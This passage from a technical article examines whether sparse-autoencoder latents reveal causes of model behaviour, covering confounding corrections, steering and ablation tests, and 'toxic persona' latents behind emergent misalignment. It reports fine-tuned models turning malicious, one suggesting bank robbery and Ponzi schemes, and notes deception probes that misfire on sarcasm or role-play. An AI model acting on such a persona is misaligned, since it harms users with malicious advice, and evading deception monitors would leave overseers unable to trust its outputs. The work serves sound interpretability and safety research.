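| Post about religion | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.40% |
| Computers, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.021 | 0.104 | 0.30% |
| Several topics per EU law | 0.286 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.25% |

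SAE matching removed most of the bias in every case, and its confidence intervals contained the true effect 91% to 95% of the time. However, it discarded more than 99% of the treated texts, because few had a match on all 128 latents. Matching only on latents that helped predict the treatment kept more of the data, up to 82% for religion, but in the three newsgroup settings the intervals then contained the true effect only 65% to 77% of the time. The number of selected latents also varied from 22 to 109 across ten of the runs with three classes, probably because many latents carry the same information about the topic.

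Zhong and colleagues also tried double machine learning, which predicts the treatment and the outcome from the text and uses both predictions to estimate the effect. With SAE latents, its estimates had a bias of 0.03 to 0.06 in the newsgroup settings and 0.13 for the EU laws, and its confidence intervals were so narrow that they never contained the true effect.

This gives some support for using latents to measure topic. But the hidden confounders were broad topics, which an SAE is likely to capture, and the treatment was separate from the text. A study of latents would be harder because the treatment is itself a latent, computed from the same text as the covariates. Matching closely on the other latents may therefore leave no prompts that differ in the one under test.

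### How latents differ from variants

Laboratories can measure genetic variants with very few errors, and a variant is the same in every study, whereas a latent depends on how the dictionary was trained. Take the merged latent from the forum example, with direction $0.8\,w_H + 0.6\,w_P$, and suppose that political argument triggers insults while hostility has no effect. After adjustment for topic, the remaining variation in the latent mostly reflects hostility, so its association with insults is close to zero. Ablating the latent would still reduce insults, because this removes part of the politics direction from the activations. The corrected test would therefore miss the latent's real effect. Absorption causes a different problem, because if the hostility latent never fires on political insults, a comparison among political prompts has no variation in the latent to use.

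Correlated variables also make attributions unstable. Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020), in *Deep interpretability for GWAS*, trained the same network twice on the same simulated genetic data with different random seeds. The two versions predicted the trait about equally well but relied on different variants. The variants were fixed, so the instability came only from the predictor. With latents, the dictionary can also change from one seed to the next.

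Another difference is that researchers choose the mixture of prompts, whereas a population's mixture of ancestry comes from its history. If the harmful prompts come from a forum about jailbreaks and the harmless ones from ordinary chat logs, any latent that responds to the forum's formatting will appear related to harm. No adjustment can fix this when source and harm coincide completely, just as Price and colleagues gained nothing from patients whose population had no controls. Even with a balanced set, Guo and colleagues found that pooling prompts from different groups mostly measures differences between those groups. The results of interventions also depend on the prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes how the choice of dataset can create a misleading average effect.

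Researchers also have the advantage of controlling the prompts, so they can write the equivalent of siblings. Two prompts could share a topic, template and length, and differ only in whether the speaker is angry. Regressing the difference in the replies on the difference in the latent's activation would then remove everything the pair shares.

The most important difference is that researchers can change a latent and run the model again. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on a task where it had to identify which of two people received an object. Latents that responded more selectively to one person's name tended to have less effect on the answer (correlation −0.56). With fifteen of these latents ablated together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. This is one small task on an old model, but it shows why even a well-corrected association is best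 used to decide which latents to ablate first.

### When the shared factor is the cause

Geneticists can usually treat ancestry as a nuisance. In a language model, the factor that makes many latents rise and fall together may be what the developer is looking for. Suppose a hostile persona $z$ varies across prompts and drives both 100 latents and the harmfulness of the replies. Let it account for half of each latent's variance, which gives each latent a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, with the persona. Let the persona's correlation with harm be 0.6. Each latent then has a correlation with harm of

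$$\sqrt{0.5} \times 0.6 \approx 0.42$$

which is easy to detect with a few hundred prompts. The first principal component of these latents is roughly their average, and it has a correlation of 0.995 with the persona. After adjustment for this component, each latent's correlation with harm falls from 0.42 to about zero. The correction has treated the persona as if it were ancestry, and the cause of the harm has disappeared from the results.

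Whether zero is the right answer for the latents themselves depends on how the persona causes harm. In one model, the persona acts through some other route and the latents only reflect it, so their true effects are zero. In another, the persona acts only through the latents, and raising any one of them by one standard deviation raises harm by 0.0084 standard deviations. If everything follows a normal distribution, the two models produce exactly the same data on latents and harm, so the adjusted estimate is zero in both cases. However, steering all 100 latents down by one standard deviation would do nothing in the first model and would reduce harm by 0.84 standard deviations in the second.

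Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, derive a general formula for this bias in methods that, like that of Price and colleagues, test one possible cause at a time while adjusting for components. It is easiest to see when all the latents depend equally on the hidden factor, so that the first component is proportional to their sum $S$. If every latent other than $j$ has effect $b$, their combined contribution to harm is

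$$b\,(S - z_j)$$

With $S$ held fixed, this falls by $b$ for every unit increase in $z_j$, so the analysis estimates latent $j$'s effect as $\beta_j - b$. If all the latents are equally harmful, every estimate is zero. A harmless latent among harmful ones would get a negative estimate, as if it prevented harm.

When the effects differ, $b$ becomes the average effect of the other latents, so the bias disappears if positive and negative effects cancel. Cancellation is fairly plausible in genetics, where alleles that are more common in one population may raise or lower the trait. It is much less plausible for a persona, because the latents that go with hostility would probably tend to push replies in the same direction. Grimmer and colleagues show that the bias can remain even with an unlimited number of possible causes.

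Putting all 100 latents into one regression does not solve the problem. The regression gives each latent an effect of 0.0084 in both models, which is correct only in the second. This effect would also be hard to detect. After controlling for the other 99 latents, each latent's correlation with harm is about 0.0074, so reaching a statistic of 23 would take roughly 400,000 prompts. Knockoffs would have the same difficulty because they also test what each latent adds to the others.

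A developer could avoid some of this by deciding in advance which shared factors are nuisances. They could include recorded topics and templates in $W$ as covariates, but leave out any component that seems to represent a persona and test it separately as a suspect. This requires someone to interpret the components, and a component could easily mix persona with topic.

### The dispute over the deconfounder

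Statisticians have debated whether many observed causes can reveal a hidden confounder. Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, argue that they can and treat the corrections of Price and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues as special cases of their method, the deconfounder. They also suggest using it to find which neurons in a brain affect behaviour, a problem similar to the one with latents.

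The deconfounder first fits a factor model to the causes, such as which actors appear in each film. It then estimates each film's hidden factors and includes them as covariates when estimating each actor's effect on revenue. Wang and Blei argue that a confounder affecting several causes must make them correlated, so no such confounder can remain if the causes are independent given the estimated factors. The researcher can check that independence against held-out data, but has to assume that no hidden confounder affects only one cause.

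*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) shows that the conclusion does not follow. One of its examples also applies to latents. Suppose two latents each fire on half of all prompts, independently of each other, and a hidden state that makes the model prone to harm is present when exactly one of them fires. Each latent is independent of the hidden state, so neither is confounded on its own. Because the latents are also independent of each other, a factor model detects no common factor. But together they determine the hidden state, so a comparison between prompts with one active latent and prompts with two would be confounded.

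Ogburn and colleagues accept that these methods can work when the factor model captures a common structure, such as kinship in genetics, that affects both the causes and the outcome. In this view, the correction works because the model captures that structure, and the independence of the causes is only a by-product.

Wang and Blei later added stronger assumptions, including that the causes come to determine the hidden confounder exactly as the number of causes grows. Ogburn and colleagues agreed that these assumptions are enough to control for confounding, but pointed out a new difficulty. If the 100 latents determine the persona exactly, some combinations of latents never occur with a given persona, so nobody can compare prompts in which the latents differ arbitrarily while the persona stays the same.

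D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, gives a linear example much like the persona case, with one hidden factor behind all the causes. A range of effects fits the data equally well, including some with the opposite sign to the true ones, and adding more causes does not narrow the range in relative terms. He also proves that, without restrictions on how the outcome depends on the causes and the confounder, the data can identify the causal effects only if there is no confounding.

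When Grimmer and colleagues repeated Wang and Blei's film analysis, the deconfounder's estimates implied that the comic-book writer Stan Lee's brief cameos had multiplied the revenue of Marvel films more than eightfold and earned them $15.5 billion. Ordinary regression without the hidden factors also gave implausible results. Adjusting for each film's budget, a measured confounder of the kind the factor model should have found, gave much more reasonable estimates.

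Wang and Blei defended the method in a reply with the same main title, *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), but advised against using it when some causes affect others, as in a time series. That advice rules out many sets of latents, because latents in early layers affect those in later ones, and latents on one token affect those on later tokens. Components computed from such a set could include part of the route by which a latent causes harm, so adjusting for them could remove part of its effect.

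The critics made the stronger case about what the correlations alone can establish. The most useful advice from the debate for latents is to measure the suspected confounder or a proxy for it. For instance, a second language model could rate how hostile the speaker in each prompt is, or label the prompt's topic. D'Amour also recommends sensitivity analysis, which reports the range of effects that fit the data. In the persona example, the range for steering all 100 latents would include both no effect and a reduction in harm of 0.84 standard deviations. Geneticists would have to accept such a range, but a developer can steer the latents and measure the effect.

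## From association to intervention

A developer who can steer or ablate a latent does not have to infer its effect from correlations. Even so, "this latent makes the model insult people" can mean three different things: the latent's activation helps predict which replies will contain insults (prediction), changing the latent changes how often the model insults people (control), or the unmodified model relies on the latent whenever it produces an insult (use). Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish the same three claims for a sentiment latent and ask for different evidence for each.

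A latent for exclamation marks might predict insults without influencing them. Steering a model with a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses it either, since a strong enough push along a "rudeness" direction could make a model rude even if it is never rude by itself. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarize the problem as "validation is not identification". None of the ten well-known interpretability papers they read had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated a successful test, such as an ablation effect, as causal support by itself. The sample was small and hand-picked, and one person coded it. A second audit covered 30 papers, but its two coders worked from titles and abstracts, where such assumptions are unlikely to be listed.

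### Why ordinary prompts cannot fix an effect

Guo and colleagues ask whether any score computed from ordinary prompts can determine what an intervention will do. Let $F(H)$ be an output of the model, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let an intervention add $\Delta(H)$ to the activations $H$. Its first-order effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

which is the edit multiplied by the slope of the output in that direction, averaged over prompts. Steering adds the same vector every time. Ablation adds $-z_i d_i$, so $\alpha$ is then the average gradient attribution with its sign reversed. (OpenAI's latent attribution rests on a first-order estimate of the same kind.)

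Ordinary prompts show a model's output only at the activations they produce. For example, a steering direction may be perpendicular to the line between two prompts' activation vectors. Two models could then give the same outputs on both prompts, and so the same correlations, even if steering in that direction raises the output in one model and lowers it in the other. Nothing computed from the prompts and their outputs could distinguish the two models. More prompts help only if their activations vary along the steering direction.

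In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the activations varied very little across prompts in the direction of the steering edit. Each group of comparable test prompts had at most eleven members, while the activation spaces had hundreds or thousands of dimensions per token. For a typical latent, the part of the edit that lay outside the observed variation was more than 99.9% as long as the whole edit. This is partly because the groups were small. A large and varied collection of prompts might make the activations vary in every direction, and one could then in principle map the output closely enough to estimate its slopes. Even then, a correlation would be a different quantity from the slope that matters.

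### Three sources of the gap

To compare an association with an effect, Guo and colleagues turn the association into a prediction. They measure how far the activation vector at the last token extends along the latent's direction, and fit a straight line that predicts the output from this reading. They then multiply the line's slope by the average change an intervention makes to the reading, and call the result the probe-implied change. They prove that the gap between this prediction and $\alpha$ is exactly the sum of two terms minus a third.

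The Stein residual comes from curvature. Suppose the activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output is the activation cubed. A line through the observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term arises when the prompts vary something that the edit does not change. If two coordinates of the activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first finds a slope of 1, although steering the first does not change the output. This term is the closest to confounding in the forum example, where hostility and political argument rise together across prompts but steering may raise only one of them. It also covers edits at tokens that the probe does not read.

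The third term, the edit-gradient covariance, matters for ablation because ablation removes more activation from some prompts than from others, and the model may be most sensitive on the prompts that lose the most. Suppose the activation is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is a quarter of the activation squared. The fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and ablation removes 1 on average, so the probe predicts a change of −0.5. The gradient estimate is −2 on the active prompts and 0 on the others, which averages to −1.

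In this example the probe happens to be right. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −0.5, and the gradient estimate is twice that size. The theorem measures how far a probe is from the first-order effect, which is an approximation. The practical case for gradients therefore depends on how well they predict the effects of real interventions.

### Predictions against real interventions

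Guo and colleagues tested this on four models, each with one dictionary at one layer. The tasks included naming a country's capital, adding two numbers and giving the last letter of a word, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They took latents already selected from ordinary prompts using a statistical importance score called FDFI, and compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length.

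| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order steering effect as a share of the probe's slope (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Ablations whose sign the gradient predicted | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations whose sign the probe predicted | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation of the gradient prediction with the real effect | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
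| Correlation of the probe prediction with the real effect | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign scores are worse than guessing because a prediction of no change counts as a miss. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no change for about a third of the latents even though their first-order effect was not negligible. Almost none of these latents fired at the last token, the only one the probe read. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the first-order effect in about 17% of cases on Llama and 40% to 54% on the other models. Reading only the last token therefore explains only part of the probe's poor score.

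Ranking latents by importance score can be misleading, as one prompt on Gemma-2-9B shows. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked latent changed this to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates those results but doesn't add evidence for them.

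When all the prompts for a task were pooled, differences between groups, meaning differences in answer and prompt length, accounted for 63% to 82% of a typical probe coefficient. This resembles population stratification, but it cannot explain the figures in the table, which all come from comparisons within groups. Correcting for these group differences was not enough to turn the association into a usable estimate of the effect.

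Gradients were also better for choosing which latents to steer, but only over a limited range of step sizes. For small steps, the latent with the largest first-order effect also had the largest actual response in all 28 combinations of model and task. When the step was as large as the latent's highest natural activation, this held in 16 combinations. At five times that size, it held in 5, little better than the 3.3 expected from random choice. In a separate test, sets of up to ten latents selected by gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets selected by correlation in all 28 combinations. Their advantage over sets selected by FDFI was too uncertain to rely on. A larger effect on the answer also may not be the one a developer wants.

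### Latents that a truth probe reads

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a case closer to safety work. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether factual statements were true while instructing it to answer deceptively. A linear probe on the model's activations separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They ranked the 16,384 latents of a dictionary by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the latent's activation. The two top-200 lists shared 22 latents, compared with about two expected by chance.

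Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The gap narrowed when the researchers computed the rankings on half the statements and ablated on the other half. Ablating the shared latents then flipped 12% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only latents and 1% for random ones. Ablating the probe-only latents mainly affected the probe, shifting its reading by 24%, while ablating the shared latents shifted it by 5%.

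When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the 16 latents with the highest gradient sensitivity, only 5.4% of answers flipped. This need not conflict with Guo and colleagues' results, because the sensitivity score ignored how active each latent was, and ablating a latent that hardly fires removes almost nothing, however sensitive the output is to it. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 latents by their contribution to the probe's reading, which depends on both alignment and activation. Ablating these flipped 17.6% of answers, close to the 18.1% flipped by removing the whole probe direction. A probe can therefore help find influential latents if the selection accounts for how strongly they fire.

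The size of the edits does not explain these differences. The shared latents accounted for 5.7% of the activation's length and the 16 most probe-aligned latents for 13.9%, yet the shared latents flipped about twice as many answers. The model also kept answering "True" or "False". Effects within a group can cancel, though. Flips peaked at 31% with 96 shared latents and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones had the opposite effect.

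The meaning of the shared latents is less clear. In one run on 800 statements, ablating them did not make the model honest. It flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents may carry information about truth, as Tiwari and colleagues believe, or they may only favour the answer "True". The experiment is good evidence that the latents control answers in one model, at one layer, but it does not show which concept is responsible.

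### Explaining a classifier and explaining the model

SHAP is a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs according to how much each adds, on average, to different subsets of the others. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied it to latents from GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained classifiers to predict from the latents whether a film review was positive, and explained the classifiers with SHAP and two gradient methods. They then steered and ablated the latents in GPT-2 itself and measured its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

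For a small neural-network classifier, the three methods' rankings of 116 latents correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The methods did no better than chance at predicting whether steering would make GPT-2's output more positive or more negative. Agreement between the methods was therefore poor evidence that they had found causes.

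SHAP was explaining a classifier that GPT-2 does not use, so this result does not necessarily mean that SHAP failed. Its explanation could be correct for the classifier and still describe GPT-2 poorly. Guo and colleagues took gradients through the language model to the output they wanted to change, which probably explains much of their better result.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the SHAP scores identified the latents whose activation had changed fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. Their measure of GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the insertions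 and 77% of the deletions, so noise may account for some of the weak agreement with steering.

### One latent, several concepts

Mueller and colleagues found that most latents in their experiments predicted only one of the four concepts they had labelled, which suggested that steering one latent would change one concept. They tested this by choosing the latent with the largest gradient attribution for each concept value, such as "past tense" or "science", and setting its activation to five times its training maximum. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept had changed. Steering strengthened the target concept, but it also changed so many others that the researchers describe the interference as widespread.

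Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the total change in the values of the other concepts. With one exception, the average score for each model and type of SAE was between 0.25 and 0.33. At 0.3, the other seven to nine values together change about three times as much as the target, so a typical one changes roughly 40% as much as the target. Some latents were much more selective, but it was hard to tell from the earlier correlation-based scores that the others would not be.

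Raising the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training text from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the interference little, so that correlation cannot be its main cause. The side effects were still predictable, because steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 or higher. A developer might therefore be able to cancel a side effect by steering a second latent in the opposite direction.

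Steering a latent can have side effects because its direction mixes several concepts, or because later layers connect a clean concept to others. For example, later layers may link scientific writing to the passive voice. Steering gives similar results in both cases.

### A merged latent with a real effect

The animal latent from the eigenvector example has the direction

$$d = 0.96\,f_1 + 0.29\,f_2$$

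where $f_1$ is "animal" and $f_2$ is "dog", a mixture that arises when dogs have no latent of their own. Suppose an output depends only on the dog component, with a slope of 1. Steering by 10 gives

$$h + 10d = h + 9.6\,f_1 + 2.9\,f_2$$

and the output rises by 2.9. The effect is real, but anyone who trusts the label "animal" will credit it to $f_1$, which has no influence on the output at all.

Several common checks would seem to confirm the mistaken conclusion. Steering by 20 raises the output by 5.8, so the effect grows with steering strength. Gradient attribution predicts the effect exactly. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with $f_2$, so steering by 10 along it changes the output by only 0.2. The latent's effect therefore looks about fourteen times as large as the control's.

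Ablation is also misleading on texts without dogs. A text about a cat has the activation $f_1$ and activates the latent at 0.96. Ablating the latent subtracts 0.28 of the dog direction from an activation that contained none, which lowers the output by 0.28. This makes it look as though "animal" had been supporting the output.

### Testing the components

The best way to address this problem is to steer along each component separately. Adding $9.6\,f_1$ leaves the output unchanged, while adding $2.9\,f_2$ raises it by 2.9. The two directions must be estimated without using the latent. In the example, the average activation for cats minus the average for texts without animals gives $f_1$, and the average for dogs minus the average for cats gives $f_2$. These estimates don't require a text that contains a dog but no animal. To separate hostility from politics, the developer would need many texts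 like the angry parking note and the calm tax post.

A developer who has not thought of dogs can still test the label. Subtracting the animal component from $d$ leaves $0.29\,f_2$, and adding 10 times this remainder still raises the output by 2.9, so the animal direction isn't causing the effect. But the test needs an accurate estimate of the animal direction. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.1 with $f_2$, steering by 9.6 along it moves the output by about 1, enough to suggest that animals matter. Mueller and colleagues' probes became less accurate once the correlation between concepts passed 0.5, so this error is most likely when concepts are strongly correlated, which is also when developers most need the test.

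Neither test works when two concepts always occur together. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons makes it choose masculine words in Spanish. If the neuron responds to "doctor", the model has a gender bias, but if it responds to "male", the model may only be applying Spanish grammar. Steering the neuron produces masculine words in both cases. Only texts with female doctors or with men in other jobs could distinguish the two explanations. The component test is also meaningless if the network represents both concepts with a single direction.

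Other controls rule out different explanations. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend null edits, which pass the activation through the SAE without changing any latent, to measure the damage from imperfect reconstruction. A researcher can also avoid that damage by adding only the change in the latents to the original activation:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here the columns of $D$ are the latents' directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are their activations before and after the edit. Edits of the same size along other latents test whether any edit this large would have the same effect. Measuring other behaviours reveals side effects. In the example, the model would also start to treat the text as being about dogs, which would be a good reason to doubt the label.

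### Steering beyond natural activations

The animal latent never exceeds 1.25 on the texts in the example, so steering by 10 takes it to at least eight times that maximum. Later layers learned to process the activations that text produces, and they may respond quite differently to others. Suppose a later neuron activates only when the strength of a concept exceeds 3, but real text never takes it above 1. Steering the concept to 10 activates the neuron and may change the model's behaviour dramatically, although the concept never has this effect in the unmodified model.

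Real models do respond differently at such strengths. Guo and colleagues steered by five times a latent's maximum activation. For 65% to 74% of the latents, the average slope of the response differed from the first-order estimate by more than half that estimate. The model's most likely first answer token changed in 30% to 68% of cases. Mueller and colleagues steered at a similar strength, so the side effects they found may not be typical of the same latents at normal activations.

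Using natural values for the latent is safer, but it does not guarantee a natural activation vector. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which we can illustrate with two activation coordinates, $(a, b)$. Suppose $a$ is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but has no effect on later layers. Suppose $b$ is 0 on all ordinary text, but changing it would change the output. If we take the direction halfway between the two axes and give a positive review the value that a negative review has along it, the activation changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$, and the output changes because of $b$.

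This direction predicts sentiment, and setting it to a natural value changes the model's answer, but the unmodified model uses neither coordinate to choose its answer. Lin and Liu note that papers on this kind of intervention usually leave several assumptions unstated, including that the model has no such dormant routes.

For better evidence of use, the developer could rewrite a calm prompt as an angry one on the same topic and check that insults become more frequent. They would then run the angry prompt again while holding the latent at its value on the calm prompt. If the insults disappear, anger may have acted through that latent. To exclude a dormant route, the edit should also move the activations only in ways that the two prompts differ. In the example with reviews, the natural difference lies entirely along $a$, and an edit restricted to $a$ has no effect. This restriction is severe,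 though. In Guo and colleagues' small groups of prompts, the part of a steering edit that lay within the natural variation was about 3% as long as the whole edit.

An intervention can also miss a latent that the model uses. If two latents carry the same information and either is enough to trigger an insult, ablating only one has no effect because the other still triggers it. The developer would have to find the second latent and ablate both. With absorption, the redundant information may be spread over dozens of latents.

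## Can harmful behaviour be traced to specific latents?

AI companies now use latents to explain harmful behaviour in their own models. A statement such as "this latent makes the model malicious" depends on four premises, which need different evidence:

1. The latent represents one concept, and its label names that concept.
2. The latent's association with the behaviour does not come from a shared cause, such as topic or training data.
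3. Changing the latent changes the behaviour without changing much else.
4. The model relies on the latent when it misbehaves without any steering.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a narrow kind of bad training makes a model behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o (training it further) on a small set of insecure code examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, one model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

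To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test prompts through the original model and nine misaligned versions of it, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose in the misaligned versions. They kept the top 1,000 and steered GPT-4o with each. For the most effective latents, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. This left ten latents that strongly controlled misalignment.

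Each latent's number is its rank by rise in activation. The most effective latent was #10, named "toxic persona". Three others, #31, #55 and #89, relate to sarcasm, and the remaining six rank between 249 and 573. None of the nine latents whose activation rose most is in the final ten, so the rise in a latent's activation was only a rough guide to its effect.

Steering GPT-4o towards latent #10 made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from #10 made them less misaligned. The rise in this latent's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

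Other researchers partly replicated these results in two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. In Llama they found an "evil persona" latent that fires on prompts to play an evil character. In Qwen they found latents for fictional villains, cruelty and sarcasm. Ablating ten such latents in one layer of each model considerably reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them, and the answers stayed coherent.

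### What the "toxic persona" latent represents

The label comes mainly from the texts on which the latent is most active. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives three examples: a Nazi pilot laughing about shooting at a crowd, a fictional character scheming to force someone into marriage, and a man bragging about a method for seducing women. All three passages quote an immoral speaker who is also gloating, so a latent for gloating could have the same top examples. To test whether the latent represents immoral speakers or gloating, one would need quotations from immoral people who speak politely or with regret, and from decent people who gloat about something harmless, such as winning at chess.

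The label has support beyond these examples, though. In chat data, the latent fires strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its rules) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Steering with it produces answers in the style of a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by rewarding bad answers. In their reasoning, some then referred to themselves as "AntiGPT" or as having a "bad boy persona". Gloating would not explain the jailbreaks or the written reasoning, so the latent probably has something to do with playing a bad character.

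It may not be the only latent that does. The directions of the ten latents are more similar to one another than those of random latents are. The model could have a small family of related concepts that this dictionary divides into "toxic persona", "sarcastic advice" and so on, and a dictionary trained with another seed might divide them differently.

### Words and settings that imitate a concept

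A plausible label for a latent, such as "reasoning", can be far from what the latent detects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* covers 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, the researchers selected the 100 latents that best separated written reasoning from ordinary web text. They then took a few of the words that most activated each latent and inserted them into ordinary text. This alone raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents. These figures include small effects and use each latent's strongest response across several ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect.

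The researchers then had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining latents. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated a latent, and paraphrased reasoning so that it no longer activated the latent. No latent met the criteria for representing reasoning. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test was severe, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and even a latent for a plain subject such as chess might fail it. The result is still strong evidence that a latent should not be labelled "reasoning" or similar just because it separates two sets of text well.

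One possible explanation is sparsity. Suppose that whenever a model reasons, a stock word such as "wait" adds a component of strength 1 along one direction, while everything else about the reasoning also has a total strength of about 1 but varies so much that it is spread randomly over 100 directions, with about 0.1 on each. If the dictionary's directions have length 1 and are fixed at right angles, minimising a loss like the SAE's, with penalty weight $\lambda$, shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the stock word keeps a strength of 0.85, but only about 5% of the squared strength of the rest survives, or about 0.04% if the rest is spread over 400 directions.

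A persona might lose its less regular parts in the same way, leaving a latent for insults or threats. But the calculation assumes that everything except the cue is spread out. If the model has a single direction for the persona, sparsity preserves that direction as easily as it preserves the stock word. Wang and colleagues also found that many of their ten latents follow properties of long passages and fire on words with no obvious connection to the label. These latents are therefore unlikely to be simple word detectors, but they could still be following tone or genre.

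Tests of deception probes found a similar problem with settings. People use probes, like latents, to detect concepts. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) applied two published probes for Llama-3.3-70B to text in which the model was not trying to fool anyone. In some cases it was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", or reciting an actor's line that was a lie. The probes classified 87% to 100% of such texts as deceptive.

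The probes did better when the model paraphrased or translated someone else's lie, raising false alarms less than 36% of the time. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, one probe raised a false alarm 96% of the time and the other 4%. Averaging the readings over the whole response may have caused some of the errors, because one of the probes was trained on unfinished statements of fact. Even so, the probes respond to falsehood or dramatic settings as well as to deception.

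The "toxic persona" latent would probably have this weakness too if someone used it to monitor individual texts, because fictional villains activate it. Wang and colleagues avoided much of the problem by comparing different models on the same prompts, since any response to the prompt's wording is about the same in each model.

### Other effects of bad training data

Fine-tuning changes many latents at once, and it also changes behaviour. The training data could therefore be a confounder.

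Wang and colleagues' best protection against this was a set of models trained on correct answers in the same subjects. These good-advice models did not become misaligned, and latent #10 separated them from the bad-advice models. Neither the subject nor fine-tuning in general can explain that difference. The comparison was less clear in the Llama and Qwen replication, where fine-tuning on good medical advice also raised the activation of many misalignment latents, though by less than bad advice did.

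Gupta and colleagues show why such controls matter. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular but harmless tastes in art, music and colours, 5.9% of its coherent answers were graded as misaligned. Training on harmless text about excrement gave 4.5%, and other researchers had reported about 4% after training on insecure code. Unusual training data may therefore cause a low rate of misalignment by weakening what the model learned before, without any evil persona. The measured rate also depends on the grading model, since replacing it changed the rate for the model trained on aesthetic tastes from 3.7% to 8.0% on identical answers. These results are a problem for studies that find small effects, but they do not explain why bad advice produced much more misalignment in GPT-4o than good advice did.

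Good and bad advice differ in style as well as correctness. Obviously wrong answers can be absurd, and the sarcasm latents were more active in models trained on them. Latent #249, which represents understatement, was more active in models trained on subtly wrong answers. The activation of latent #10 may also have risen partly because of the style of the answers. Adjusting for what the ten latents share would not solve this confounding, because what they share could be the persona itself.

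### How selective steering is

Steering with #10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making its answers less factual, whereas steering with the sarcasm latent #31 did cause factual errors. This difference is good evidence that steering does more than damage the model in general. But each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, which no single latent reproduced. Steered answers were also sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly, and OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

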